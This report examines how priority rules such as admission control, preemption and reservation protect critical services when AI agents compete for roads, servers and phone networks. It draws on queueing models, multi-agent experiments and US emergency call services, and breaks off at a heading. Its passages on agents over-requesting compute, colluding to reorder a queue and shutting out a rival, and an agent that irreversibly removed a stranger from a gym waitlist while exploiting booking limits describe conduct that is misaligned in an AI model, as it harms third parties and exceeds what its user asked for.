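# Guaranteeing priority for critical services when autonomous agents compete for shared infrastructure

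## What a guarantee of priority consists of

Priority rules determine who goes first when a shared resource runs short. Telephone networks, power grids and radio bands have long had them, chiefly to protect critical services, which are those whose interruption endangers life, safety or other essential services. Examples include an ambulance, an emergency call or a gas compressor that feeds power plants. The rules matter most in overload, when demand for a resource exceeds its capacity. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as driving, booking, buying or sending requests, now add to that demand. An agent that takes the last free slot for its owner may delay an ambulance without aiming to cause harm. A collateral effect is harm of this kind, which an agent causes to third parties while pursuing its own goal, and priority rules are one way to limit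 it.

Each car crash in New Orleans brings 20 or more calls to the city's 911 centre, its director Karl Fasold said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. A person calling about a heart attack has to wait behind them, because "the queue is blind", as Alex Dizengof put it in Government Technology. Dizengof is a cofounder of Carbyne, which makes the AI tool the centre uses to screen repeat calls. Nobody can know which waiting call is the heart attack until somebody answers it, so the tool takes calls that are probably repeats out of the queue. It takes a call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported, according to *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* from OPCD, the district that runs the centre. Callers who mean that crash can get an update from the tool, and everyone else goes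 through to a human, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026).

### The tools, from mildest to strongest

The New Orleans screen is a form of admission control, which decides at the entrance which requests may use a resource. It does not affect requests already admitted. Admission control often works with priority classes, which are groups of users or requests that go ahead of others. *RSVP Extensions for Admission Priority* (Le Faucheur, Polk and Carlberg, 2011) describes how internet routers can combine the two when an application asks them to hold bandwidth for a call. The operator can let priority calls exceed the limit that stops ordinary ones, or keep part of the link's capacity for priority calls only.

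Reservation means holding back capacity for a priority class. It is stronger than checking requests as they arrive because it commits the operator before any emergency starts, but strictly reserved capacity sits idle whenever the priority class does not need it.

Queue priority determines which request is served next when capacity frees up. *Communications Resource Priority for the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Schulzrinne and Polk, 2006), the standard that adds priority labels to internet phone calls, contains a typical version. The equipment serves the highest-priority queue that has requests waiting and, by default, takes the one that has waited longest. It may also drop lower-priority requests that are still waiting. Schulzrinne and Polk do not count that as preemption, since those calls have not begun.

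Preemption takes capacity away from a user who already holds it and gives it to one in a higher class. Under the same standard, a high-priority call can preempt several ordinary calls if ending one would not free enough bandwidth, while calls of equal rank normally do not preempt each other. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* distinguishes interrupted jobs that resume where they stopped, those that start again from the beginning and those that are lost. A paused computation can resume where it stopped, while a phone call that the network cuts off is lost.

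Load shedding is the most drastic measure, in which the operator cuts off some users, primarily to keep the whole system from collapsing. A critical user keeps its service only if the operator knows to spare it.

### What priority buys in a simple queue

A small model shows how much these tools differ. One server handles one request at a time and can complete μ = 10 a minute, so a request needs 6 seconds of service on average. Service times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and requests arrive at random, independently of each other. Critical requests arrive at a rate of λ₁ = 1 a minute and agents' requests at 8.5, for a total of λ = 9.5. The server is therefore busy 95% of the time, which is close to overload.

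With first come, first served, critical requests spend the same mean time in the system as any others. That time, which includes waiting and service, is 1/(μ − λ) = 1/0.5 = 2 minutes. The server has 5% of its capacity to spare, but random arrivals bunch up, and at this load a new request finds on average 19 others ahead of it. Serving those at 6 seconds each takes 114 seconds, and the new request's own service brings the total to 120.

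If critical requests go to the head of the line without interrupting the request in service, they take about 12.3 seconds on average, including service. The calculation follows Virtamo's lecture notes, *Priority queues*. The server is busy with probability 0.95, and the job in progress has 6 seconds left on average, however long it has already run, because service times are exponential. It therefore delays a new critical request by 5.7 seconds on average. The new request must also wait for any critical requests already in line. If its mean wait is W, these add 0.1W, because critical requests use a tenth of the server's capacity. So W = 5.7 + 0.1W, which makes W about 6.3 seconds. Adding the mean service time of 6 seconds gives about 12.3.

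With preemption, a critical request also interrupts any agent request in service, so only other critical requests can delay it. Its mean time in the system is 1/(μ − λ₁), which is 1/9 of a minute, or 6.7 seconds. This time does not depend on the agents' arrival rate, and Virtamo calls the lower classes "invisible" in this case. The table gives the mean time in the system for a critical request as agents send more requests.

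| Agents' requests per minute | First come, first served | Priority without preemption | Priority with preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 s | 10.0 s | 6.7 s |
| 8.5 | 120 s | 12.3 s | 6.7 s |
| 8.9 | 600 s | 12.6 s | 6.7 s |
| 20 | grows without limit | 12.7 s | 6.7 s |

In the last row, agents alone request twice as much work as the server can do. Their queue grows for as long as the overload lasts, but critical requests still get through in 6.7 seconds. That time does not depend on agents arriving at random, and it would be the same even if they all arrived in the same second.

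No other ordering would bring the mean time for critical jobs below 6.7 seconds. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan, 2026) studies queues such as those in data centres that serve AI jobs. It uses a lower bound on the mean time any class can achieve, equal to the class's mean service time divided by one minus the share of capacity the class itself uses. Here that is 6/0.9, or 6.7 seconds. Only a faster server, shorter critical jobs or fewer of them would reduce that time.

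Moving critical requests to the front of the queue saves about 108 seconds, and preemption saves less than 6 more. An operator with short jobs might reasonably decide that the extra saving doesn't justify interrupting people's work.

Strict reservation does badly in this model. Suppose the operator splits the server and gives critical requests a slice that can complete 2 a minute. Their mean time is then 1/(2 − 1) = 1 minute, but the remaining capacity of 8 a minute is too small for the 8.5 requests a minute that agents send. Any slice small enough to keep the agents' queue finite (under 1.5 a minute) leaves critical requests with a mean time above 120 seconds, which is worse than with no priority at all. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reservation, because a slice of one server is slower than the whole server, whereas a reserved telephone line carries a call as fast as any other line.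 Even so, letting agents borrow capacity that they must give back works much better here than reserving it.

Preemption speeds up critical requests by delaying agents' requests, which take about 133 seconds on average instead of 120. This follows from Kleinrock's conservation law, which holds that changing the order of service can only move waiting time between classes, when each class is weighted by its load. Virtamo proves this from the fact that the backlog of unfinished work is the same whatever order the server takes it in. This form of the law covers service without interruption, but the same balance holds under preemption when service times are exponential with equal means. Each critical request finishes 113 seconds sooner, and because critical requests are few, that time is spread across 8.5 agent requests, adding about 13 seconds to each.

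Even when everything works, a guarantee of priority only lowers the odds of a long delay. The 6.7 seconds is a mean, and a caller in trouble cares about the slow cases. In this model, the time a critical request spends in the system is exponentially distributed, so about one in twenty takes longer than 20 seconds and roughly one in 8,000 takes longer than a minute. Under first come, first served, 61% of them take longer than a minute.

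### Four conditions for the guarantee

Everything in the last column of the table depends on assumptions that the model makes silently. Written out, they form four conditions, and a real mechanism can fail any one of them while it meets the other three:

1. The list of critical users is correct, and nobody else can claim the status.
2. Critical demand alone fits within capacity.
3. Lower classes yield in time.
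4. The control path, meaning the channel and equipment that carry the order to give priority or to yield, survives the emergency.

In the model, critical requests are already identified to the server. Real operators have to identify them and can make two kinds of error. They may leave a critical user off the list, which puts that user back among the agents with a mean of 133 seconds. Or they may accept a false claim that a request is critical, which adds to λ₁ and slows the real emergencies. Schulzrinne and Polk warned that whoever gains priority also gains a way to deny service to others. Under their standard, equipment should check who is making a request and whether that user may claim the priority level on its label, and reject the request if not. New Orleans has no such list, since anyone may have a heart attack, and a caller's location within 200 metres of a crash only suggests what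 the caller wants.

Even a perfect list of critical users cannot prevent a shortage among them. At 9 critical requests a minute, the requests take a mean of 60 seconds under preemption, even with no agents in the system. At 10 or more, their queue grows without limit, although they wait only for each other. A disaster increases critical demand. It also breaks the assumption that critical requests arrive independently, because one earthquake causes thousands of people to call at the same time.

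How quickly the lower classes must yield depends on how long their jobs last. Without preemption, the mean time for critical users never passed 12.7 seconds in the table, but only because agents' jobs were as short as everyone else's. If agents' jobs average a minute and agents keep the server permanently busy, that mean rises to 67 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for one job to finish. Long jobs are a realistic possibility when the server is an AI system because, as Elmachtoub and colleagues point out, deeper reasoning can improve a model's output but occupies the computer for longer. Preemption would bring the mean back to 6.7 seconds if it is instant. If an interrupted user needs 30 seconds to get out of the way, as a car in a narrow street might, the critical user waits those 30 seconds too.

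The control path is the easiest of the four to overlook because the model omits it and assumes that the server detects a critical request immediately, without using any capacity. In an internet phone network, the label travels inside a message that some machine has to read, and that machine can also run short of capacity. Under Schulzrinne and Polk's standard, a new call may preempt an established call but not the processing of another request, and a device that cannot handle the volume of messages can answer even an authorised priority request with "service unavailable". Older equipment that does not recognise the label normally treats the call as ordinary. An emergency call can therefore fail before the network allocates a line, even when there are plenty of lines it could clear.

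### What AI agents change

This mathematics is not new, and people have always crowded each other out. Agents differ from people in that they are more numerous, persistent and faster, and many of them run on the same models.

People make more requests when requests are easier to make. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in requests to AI. Some German social courts, for example, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. This evidence is limited because the method cannot show that AI caused any given surge, and because in almost every case people used a language model to write the text and then submitted it themselves. But the link between ease and demand predates AI. When Boston introduced an app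 for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%. Growth of that kind would move a 911 centre that answers calls in order of arrival down the first column of the table.

Persistence matters most at admission control, which works partly because people who are turned away go and do something else. Schmitz and colleagues list agent capabilities that would keep a request alive after a person had given up, including repeatedly checking a case, making follow-up calls and handling rejections. If a hundred agents each retry every ten seconds, they send 600 requests a minute to the admission controller of a server that can complete 10 a minute. The controller may protect the server, but it is part of the control path and has its own capacity limit.

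Shared models bring the risk of synchronised demand, in which many users make the same choice at the same moment because they follow the same signal or rule. In December 2022, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash alerts in one weekend from skiers' phones and watches, The Colorado Sun (2022) reported. None involved an emergency. The devices all treated the sudden stops common in skiing as possible car crashes. Staff had to sort out each alert, and because the centre answered calls in the order they came, any of them could have delayed a caller in real danger. Those devices were much simpler than agents and followed a fixed rule. Agents built on the same model could respond alike to far more varied signals, such as a road closure or a price, though experiments are needed to show how they behave in practice.

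Agents can fill a resource before a human operator notices the surge, so priority can't depend on somebody deciding to switch it on. Agents can also give up resources faster than people can. A software agent could release a booking or pause a computation within a fraction of a second of being ordered to, as long as the order reaches it and its developers built it to obey.

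## How AI agents behave when capacity is scarce

In 2026 several researchers put AI agents into simple games where they competed for roads, servers or computing time. These games and an incident at an Australian gym point to three separate problems. The first is synchronised demand, which can overload one resource while another stands empty, even if no agent asks for more than its share. The second is over-requesting, where agents ask for more than their share, whether or not they act alike. The third is queue tampering, where an agent changes the order of the queue, which it can do with a single request. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others. For example, capping the size of each request does not stop fifty drivers from all picking the same road.

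### Fifty agents and two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 agents chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. If n agents took a road, the trip on it lasted 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so everyone's trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all took the same road. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own last five trips and an instruction to consider how others might react to the same information.

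Only the daily broadcast varied. The table gives the median result of ten runs for each version.

| Daily broadcast | Mean trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | Almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 min | Swung between the roads, less violently |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 min | Stayed near an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 min | About 96% used the same road |

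Drivers who tossed coins would average 60.8 minutes, so none of the broadcasts beat chance.

The first row shows that agents can converge on the same choice without receiving a common message. In one run, 29 agents took one road and 21 took the other, which was faster. The next day, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so 48 of the 50 agents took the same road.

The warning produced a different, persistent jam. Most agents avoided the recommended road, apparently because they expected a crowd there, so it stayed nearly empty and the next day's broadcast recommended it again with the same warning. On a day when 47 agents use one road and 3 use the other, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one agent switched, it would be the fourth driver on the other road and would need 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, about 69 minutes less. On an average day, only 7% of the agents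 changed roads. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and the jam persisted in every run.

Game theorists would expect even selfish drivers to spread out here, since anyone on the crowded road gains by leaving it. By crowding together, the agents failed their own owners as well as each other. In a sample of 2,750 explanations the agents wrote for their choices, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, although such explanations may not match what the model actually computes.

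A better message shortens travel times, but not immediately. When plain travel times replaced the warning on day 31, between 96% and 100% of the agents took the empty road and jammed it. The mean travel time fell only after that, to between 67 and 74 minutes.

Warning some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, the mean trip took 71 minutes when every agent received only travel times, 65 when five agents received the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. About 70% of the agents with only travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, compared with 4% of those with the warning. If 30% of the agents get the warning, the share choosing that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or almost exactly half.

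The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither settled permanently on one road. GPT-5.4 mini also did better when it could reason before answering, averaging 70 and 75 minutes under the warning at two reasoning settings. But reasoning did not prevent jams in every model. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, jammed one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including five in which it had received the tip without any warning.

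### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people, who played in twelve groups of 20 and earned a larger bonus for shorter trips. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes with plain travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, about the same as if they had chosen by coin toss. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes with the same two messages.

Some people usually took the recommended road, and others usually avoided it. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took that road on fewer than a tenth of the days, while only 11 of 120 people did. This variety among people, rather than a better reading of the situation, is a plausible reason for their even split, though the experiment did not isolate it. The comparison between people and agents is also loose, because the agents played at a different time and for no money.

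In another 24 groups, people and agents shared the roads, all under the warning. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and by the last ten days they chose it 95% of the time. Their trips averaged 44 minutes over the game, while the agents' averaged 80. The formula gives similar times if all 15 agents take one road (20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes) and all 5 people take the other (40 minutes). With 5 agents and 15 people, people and agents both averaged about 61 minutes.

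So the cost of synchronised demand in this game fell on the agents, and would have fallen on their owners if they had had any. The people came out ahead. I would not expect bystanders to be so lucky in general

The people here could take an empty road, but somebody whose house or hospital is on the crowded road would have to wait with the agents.

### Crowding a recovered server

The same pattern appears with computers. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs a round and server B could complete two. Agents whose requests failed could try again in the next round.

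In a preliminary test, both servers worked throughout, and the GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents in a group first went to server A, which served six. The ten that A rejected then moved to server B, which served two, and the remaining eight went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. Each group had completed 14 jobs after three rounds, although the two servers could have finished all 16 in two rounds. Agents that could not see the counts finished the jobs sooner.

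In the main experiment, A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as down. Agents rarely discovered the recovery themselves. In one controlled test, no agent tried A in any of 1,152 decisions unless its instructions mentioned that A could recover. To inform the agents of the recovery, the researchers used code to send one agent to A, where its job succeeded. They then showed a record of that success to the nine agents that still had jobs, with one round left before the deadline. The agents could not message each other or see each other's choices.

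If m agents request server A, which can complete up to 6 jobs, and b agents request server B, which can complete up to 2, the servers complete min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs in total.

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Four of the five models tested ended up in or near the first row. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs, while B stood idle. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs. An agent that joined the other eight at A had a 6 in 9 chance of being served, but it would certainly have been served at B.

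The news was true and helped some models. It raised Sol's completions from 2.1 to 6, but made little difference to Luna and Haiku in the same test because many of their agents were already trying A without it.

Crowding causes a loss only when capacity and time are both short. If six jobs were left instead of nine, A could serve them all, and if there were a second round before the deadline, agents could resubmit the three jobs that A rejected. Even when both are short, synchronised demand alone does not defeat a priority guarantee, because preemption in the queue model works even if all the agents arrive at once.

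### Giving agents distinct numbers

Nine copies of a model with the same prompt all have the same probability of choosing A, though their answers may differ by chance. If they choose independently, the group does best when that probability is 74%, which gives an average of 7.4 completed jobs. In most cases, the models' actual probabilities were far more lopsided.

Telling the agents about the competition did not fix this. When Ezaki and colleagues stated in the prompt that nine agents were active, Haiku still chose A every time. Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another. As with the road warning, every agent received the extra information in the same form, so it gave them no reason to choose differently from one another.

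Giving each agent a private random number between 0 and 1, without explaining its purpose, helped in two models. Sol's agents used the number to follow a rule they had not been given. In one test, they never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was 0.7 or higher. An average of 1.8 agents per group chose B, which had room for two, and completions rose from 6.0 to 7.5.

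To test whether the numbers helped simply by being in the prompt, the researchers distributed 24 numbers in two ways. In one version, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other, each agent received a different one. Across all the groups, the same prompts appeared equally often in both versions.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Distinct numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
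| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A in both versions, 160 and 158 out of 216. But when all the agents in a group held the same high number, most of them went to B, which could serve only two. This is good evidence that the benefit came from the differences between agents.

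Giving each agent a random number has limits as a remedy, because the model must use the number well. Haiku did so only when an explicit rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B. When the rule left the other agents free to choose, Haiku's completions rose from 6.00 to 7.33, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of its free agents also went to B. When the rule also sent all the others to A, Haiku and Sol obeyed exactly and each completed 7.46 jobs. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Even perfect obedience leaves the size of each group to chance, so completing all eight jobs every time requires someone to assign the places. Random delays for car chargers likewise make identical devices behave differently.

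### Scarcity and the right rate of access

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied how overload depends on the ratio of capacity to population. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Their models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) were very small, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and several years old. They did not reason about the game. Each model read a string of digits giving the number of users in recent rounds and assigned probabilities to the next digit. Separate code added up the probabilities that demand would stay within capacity, then made a weighted random choice about whether the agent would try to use the resource. In some versions, an agent could also be biased toward acting against its model's forecast.

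Johnson compared five populations of agents sharing a limited resource, from identical agents with no learning to diverse agents that learned and formed groups. When the resource had room for more than about 60% of the agents, the most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. When it had room for less than about half, the ranking reversed and the simplest population did best. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should use the same cheap software in every car.

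The simplest population had an advantage that weakens this conclusion. Johnson set its agents to try with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, here 2/7, so average demand matched capacity exactly. The other agents did not know the capacity and had no such setting. The result under scarcity is therefore stronger evidence that knowing the correct rate helps than that intelligence is dangerous. Even at the correct rate, more than two of the seven agents will try at once by chance in about 32% of rounds, an overload that a rota would prevent.

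One part of Johnson's result supports the case against synchronised demand. When capacity was scarce, the population with the worst results consisted of identical agents that learned from experience, because all seven could end up making the same choice at the same time.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested commercial models in a similar game, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. Larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random with the correct probability would have overloaded it in 26% to 31%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs with large and small models also differed in other conditions.

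The coin-toss standard is also harsh. The agents were told to maximise their own points, which they scored by using the resource when there was room or by staying away when too many others tried to use it. Suppose three agents compete for one place and each tries with probability p. An agent that tries scores if both others stay away, with probability (1 − p)², and an agent that stays away scores if both others try, with probability p². The two are equal at p = 1/2, and at that rate two or more agents collide in half of all rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to what sensible selfish players would produce. The larger models did worse than that, but they were never given the operator's goal of avoiding overload.

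### Asking for more than a fair share

In the games so far, an agent could request only one trip, job or place. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose how much to request. Five agents producing images, text, video, code and speech shared a server with 20 units of computing power. An equal share was 4 units, but each agent could request between 2 and 8 a round, and more power meant better output.

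If the total request X exceeded 20 units, the server multiplied every request by (20/X)². When all five agents ask for 8 units, X is 40 and each receives 8 × (20/40)² = 2 units, which is half its fair share. Half of the server's capacity goes unused.

An agent still gets more power by requesting more. If four agents request 4 units each and a fifth requests 8, the total is 24 and the server scales every request by 0.69. The fifth agent gets 5.6 units and the others get 2.8 each. Under this formula, an agent that wants as much power as possible in a given round should request 8, whatever the others do. The other four agents' loss is a side effect, since the fifth gains nothing from their having less.

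Huang and colleagues tested three prompts. One prioritized the agent's own quality, another prioritized avoiding overload, and the third stated both goals without ranking them. The agents also received a report on allocations and cuts each round. Overload persisted under all three prompts, though it was milder when the agent's own quality did not come first. Some agents kept their requests high and left others to cut back.

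This experiment was small, with five rounds and three repetitions of each prompt, and its penalty was unusually wasteful. But the formula shows a clear incentive to over-request, and the remedy does not depend on the agents' good intentions. A server that admitted no more than 4 units from each agent would never overload. Such a cap is a form of admission control, and it works only if an agent cannot pose as several users. Where needs differ, the operator has to ask agents how much they require, and they can misreport it. Floods of requests to governments are also a form of over-requesting, with too many requests rather than requests that are too large.

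### Changing the order of the queue

Some systems let users influence the queue, and agents can use this against a rival without breaking any rule. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C queued in that order for one graphics processor. Each had a job with a 6-hour stage followed by a 4-hour stage. The price was low for the first 20 hours, then rose fivefold, and the agents could not afford either stage at the higher price. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue if it went to the back itself.

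In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage, but never for B, which was already next in line. When the move was free, A and C tended to take turns favouring each other. Their four stages took 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours, which filled the cheap period exactly and left B unable to do its job at all. When each move carried a fee of $80, A and C stopped favouring each other sooner, and fewer trials ended with an agent shut out.

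However, by shutting B out, A and C completed two jobs. If nobody had changed the order, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours and no agent could have completed its second, so no jobs would have finished. An operator who counted only finished jobs would have concluded that the alliance made the queue work better.

The agent in the Australian gym case went further, because it interfered with a stranger's place on a waiting list, which its user had no right to change. According to a news account quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to book gym classes for him. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested this by removing the person in first place. It had also found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Axios'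 *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes Andrew's question as a request to move him up, but in neither account did he ask the agent to remove anyone.

The agent could not undo the removal, according to ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. ASD calls removals like this specification gaming, which means reaching a stated goal by a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. The shortcut also achieved little, since removing one person moves the fourth in line only to third.

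The harm was a lost place in a fitness class, and one incident can't show how often agents do this. But it shows why tampering is the most serious of the three problems for guaranteeing priority. With a crowd of agents, or a greedy one, the operator still has a correct record of who should go first and can apply priority rules to it. An agent that edits the record defeats those rules, and the operator may keep serving people in the wrong order without noticing. Neither distinct numbers nor a cap on requests would have protected the person in first place. ASD recommends that a human approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users, and that online services properly authenticate their users.

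### What simple games cannot show

Real infrastructure offers more choices than two roads or two servers. Drivers can leave later, take a third route or stay at home, which may spread agents out. Agents may instead crowd together if one popular navigation service sends the same message to a whole city. The road game cannot show which would happen. Its prompts also included an instruction to think about other drivers' reactions, which may have encouraged agents to avoid the recommended road.

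Most of the large groups in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, whereas public networks will carry agents from several companies, with different instructions and memories. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined several models under the same message, so it remains unclear how much a mixture would help. Even a single model's behavior varied. In the server experiments, the share of Luna's agents that tried the recovered server without any news of its recovery ranged from 27% to 52% between test sessions with identical prompts, so an operator could not rely on a single measurement when planning.

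Overload also does less harm in a game. A jammed road is clear again the next morning, and a server that rejects three jobs still serves six, but a real power grid can collapse under excess demand and take hours to restart. The scoring can also overstate the benefit of holding back. In both games Johnson worked on, an agent won a point for staying away from an overloaded resource, whereas a hospital device that holds back its alarm gains nothing.

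None of the games included a critical user, a priority class or an operator who could order agents to give way. They therefore show how agents create an overload, but not how long an ambulance would wait during one or whether the agents would obey an order to give way.

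## Priority for emergency phone calls

Unlike those games, telephone networks have critical users, operators who can put them first, and a record of real emergencies. The US government runs two priority services on the phone companies' ordinary networks, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) for landlines and the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) for mobile phones. Both help a small group of enrolled callers get through when the networks are congested.

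### A landline call, step by step

A GETS subscriber dials an access number from almost any phone, enters a personal identification number (PIN) at the tone and then enters the number to call, according to GAO's *Emergency Communications* (2009), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress. One of three long-distance carriers checks the PIN, according to *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service Frequently Asked Questions* by CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, which now runs both services. The network then gives the call a priority mark, which the *GETS Brochure* calls "High Probability of Completion".

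If every line on the route is busy, the call waits up to 30 seconds for one to come free. The network can also send it around the blockage or through a second or third carrier, and it exempts the call from the restrictions that phone companies place on ordinary calls during congestion. The alternative routes give the call access to more lines, which reordering a queue cannot do.

GETS doesn't help with the first part of a call. A caller needs a dial tone to reach the access number, and a GETS call from a mobile phone has no priority until it reaches the landline network, according to CISA. The PIN check is also part of the control path and could fail in an emergency, in which case GETS lets calls through unchecked. That may admit some impostors, but it does less harm than shutting out every responder in the country.

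### Who is on the list

To enrol, an organisation must perform one of five kinds of work, ranging from national security leadership to disaster recovery. A contact person there decides which colleagues get access and confirms the list every year. In 2009 GAO checked the records of 85 former officials and found that 4 of 15 former heads of federal departments and agencies still had active accounts. Carriers also look for signs of fraud, such as one PIN being used from several phones at once. The National Communications System (NCS), which ran the services at the time, investigated 45 suspicious calls in 2008 and found that all were legitimate. The services rely mainly on the list of approved users to prevent false claims, though penalties can also deter them.

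The bigger problem was that too few people subscribed. NCS estimated that between 2 million and 10 million Americans did work critical to emergencies or national security, but only 227,614 people subscribed to GETS in April 2009. Fees deterred some people from subscribing to WPS, the mobile service, which cost up to $4.50 a month plus 75 cents a minute. Forty-three governors subscribed to GETS, but only eight subscribed to WPS.

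WPS is now free, and more people are eligible. Older guidance from NPSTC, a national council for public safety communications, reserved WPS for key leaders and their direct support staff. CISA now recommends both services for police officers and firefighters of every rank, and for media relations staff. By 2022 WPS had more than 606,000 users, according to *Review of Rules and Requirements for Priority Services* (2022), an order from the FCC, the US communications regulator. In 2009 NCS was considering a goal of about 225,000. Mobile networks have grown since then, but having more users still makes it harder to fit all critical demand within capacity.

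### A mobile call

Mobile callers face an earlier bottleneck, because a phone needs a radio channel from a nearby base station before the network can route its call. A WPS subscriber dials *272 before the number. GAO reports that if all the channels are busy, the call waits up to 28 seconds for the next one. The network orders waiting calls by priority level and then by time of arrival.

There are five levels:

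1. Executive leaders, such as the president, governors, mayors and their staff, along with a few technicians who are essential to restoring mobile networks
2. Managers of disaster response and military command
3. Police, fire, ambulance and hospital personnel
4. Utilities, transport and financial services
5. Disaster recovery, including shelters

An ambulance crew therefore ranks below a mayor's staff. This assumes that coordinating the response matters more than any single rescue, which is debatable when the mayor's office is calling about something other than the response. The ranking may rarely matter because, according to CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)*, carriers use the levels only in extreme congestion.

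Congestion further along the network can still block a call that has obtained a radio channel. GAO reports that WPS therefore works best with GETS, and CISA offers a smartphone app that dials both. Neither service is for calling 911. Dialling *272 before 911 brings no benefit and causes the emergency centre to lose the caller's location.

### Why the network waits instead of hanging up

*Priority Preemption LMR LTE* describes how an emergency button on police radio systems can immediately take a channel from another user. GETS never takes channels from calls in progress, and CISA states that WPS doesn't either. In *Providing Emergency Services in Public Cellular Networks*, Zhou and Beard write that preemption is not allowed in the United States because of its side effects. Without limits, preemption tends to use up the channels meant for the public, and it can annoy people whose calls are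 cut off.

At a large base station, a priority caller at the head of the queue rarely waits long. Suppose the station has 50 channels, a typical number according to Zhou and Beard, and calls last three minutes on average. When every channel is busy, one comes free about every 180/50 = 3.6 seconds, so cutting off another call would save the priority caller less than four seconds on average. If call lengths follow an exponential distribution, the chance that no channel comes free within 28 seconds is e^(−28/3.6), or about 1 in 2,400. The same arithmetic applies to a landline route with 50 lines. Waits are much longer at a small station with five channels, where one comes free every 36 seconds and the caller at the head of the queue would time out after 28 seconds in 46% of cases.

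Cutting off a call also does more harm than refusing one, and Zhou and Beard note that mobile operators commonly regard it as much worse. The network can't tell what an ordinary call is about, so it might cut off a nurse who never enrolled for priority.

WPS also limits how much capacity priority callers can use. Zhou and Beard cite an agreement between the US government and mobile operators that guaranteed the public at least 75% of channel capacity. One way to meet this guarantee is to offer every fourth freed channel to the priority queue and the rest to ordinary callers. If no priority caller is waiting, the fourth channel also goes to an ordinary caller, whereas strict reservation would leave it idle.

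The limit can cause critical users' calls to fail. At the 50-channel station, about 16.7 channels come free each minute, and the priority queue gets about 4.2 of them. If 10 priority callers a minute need a channel, most of them fail, even though the station could have served them all. So critical demand has to fit within a quarter of the station's capacity. But the limit also protects people whom no priority list could include, such as a parent trying to reach a doctor.

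### What changed in 2022

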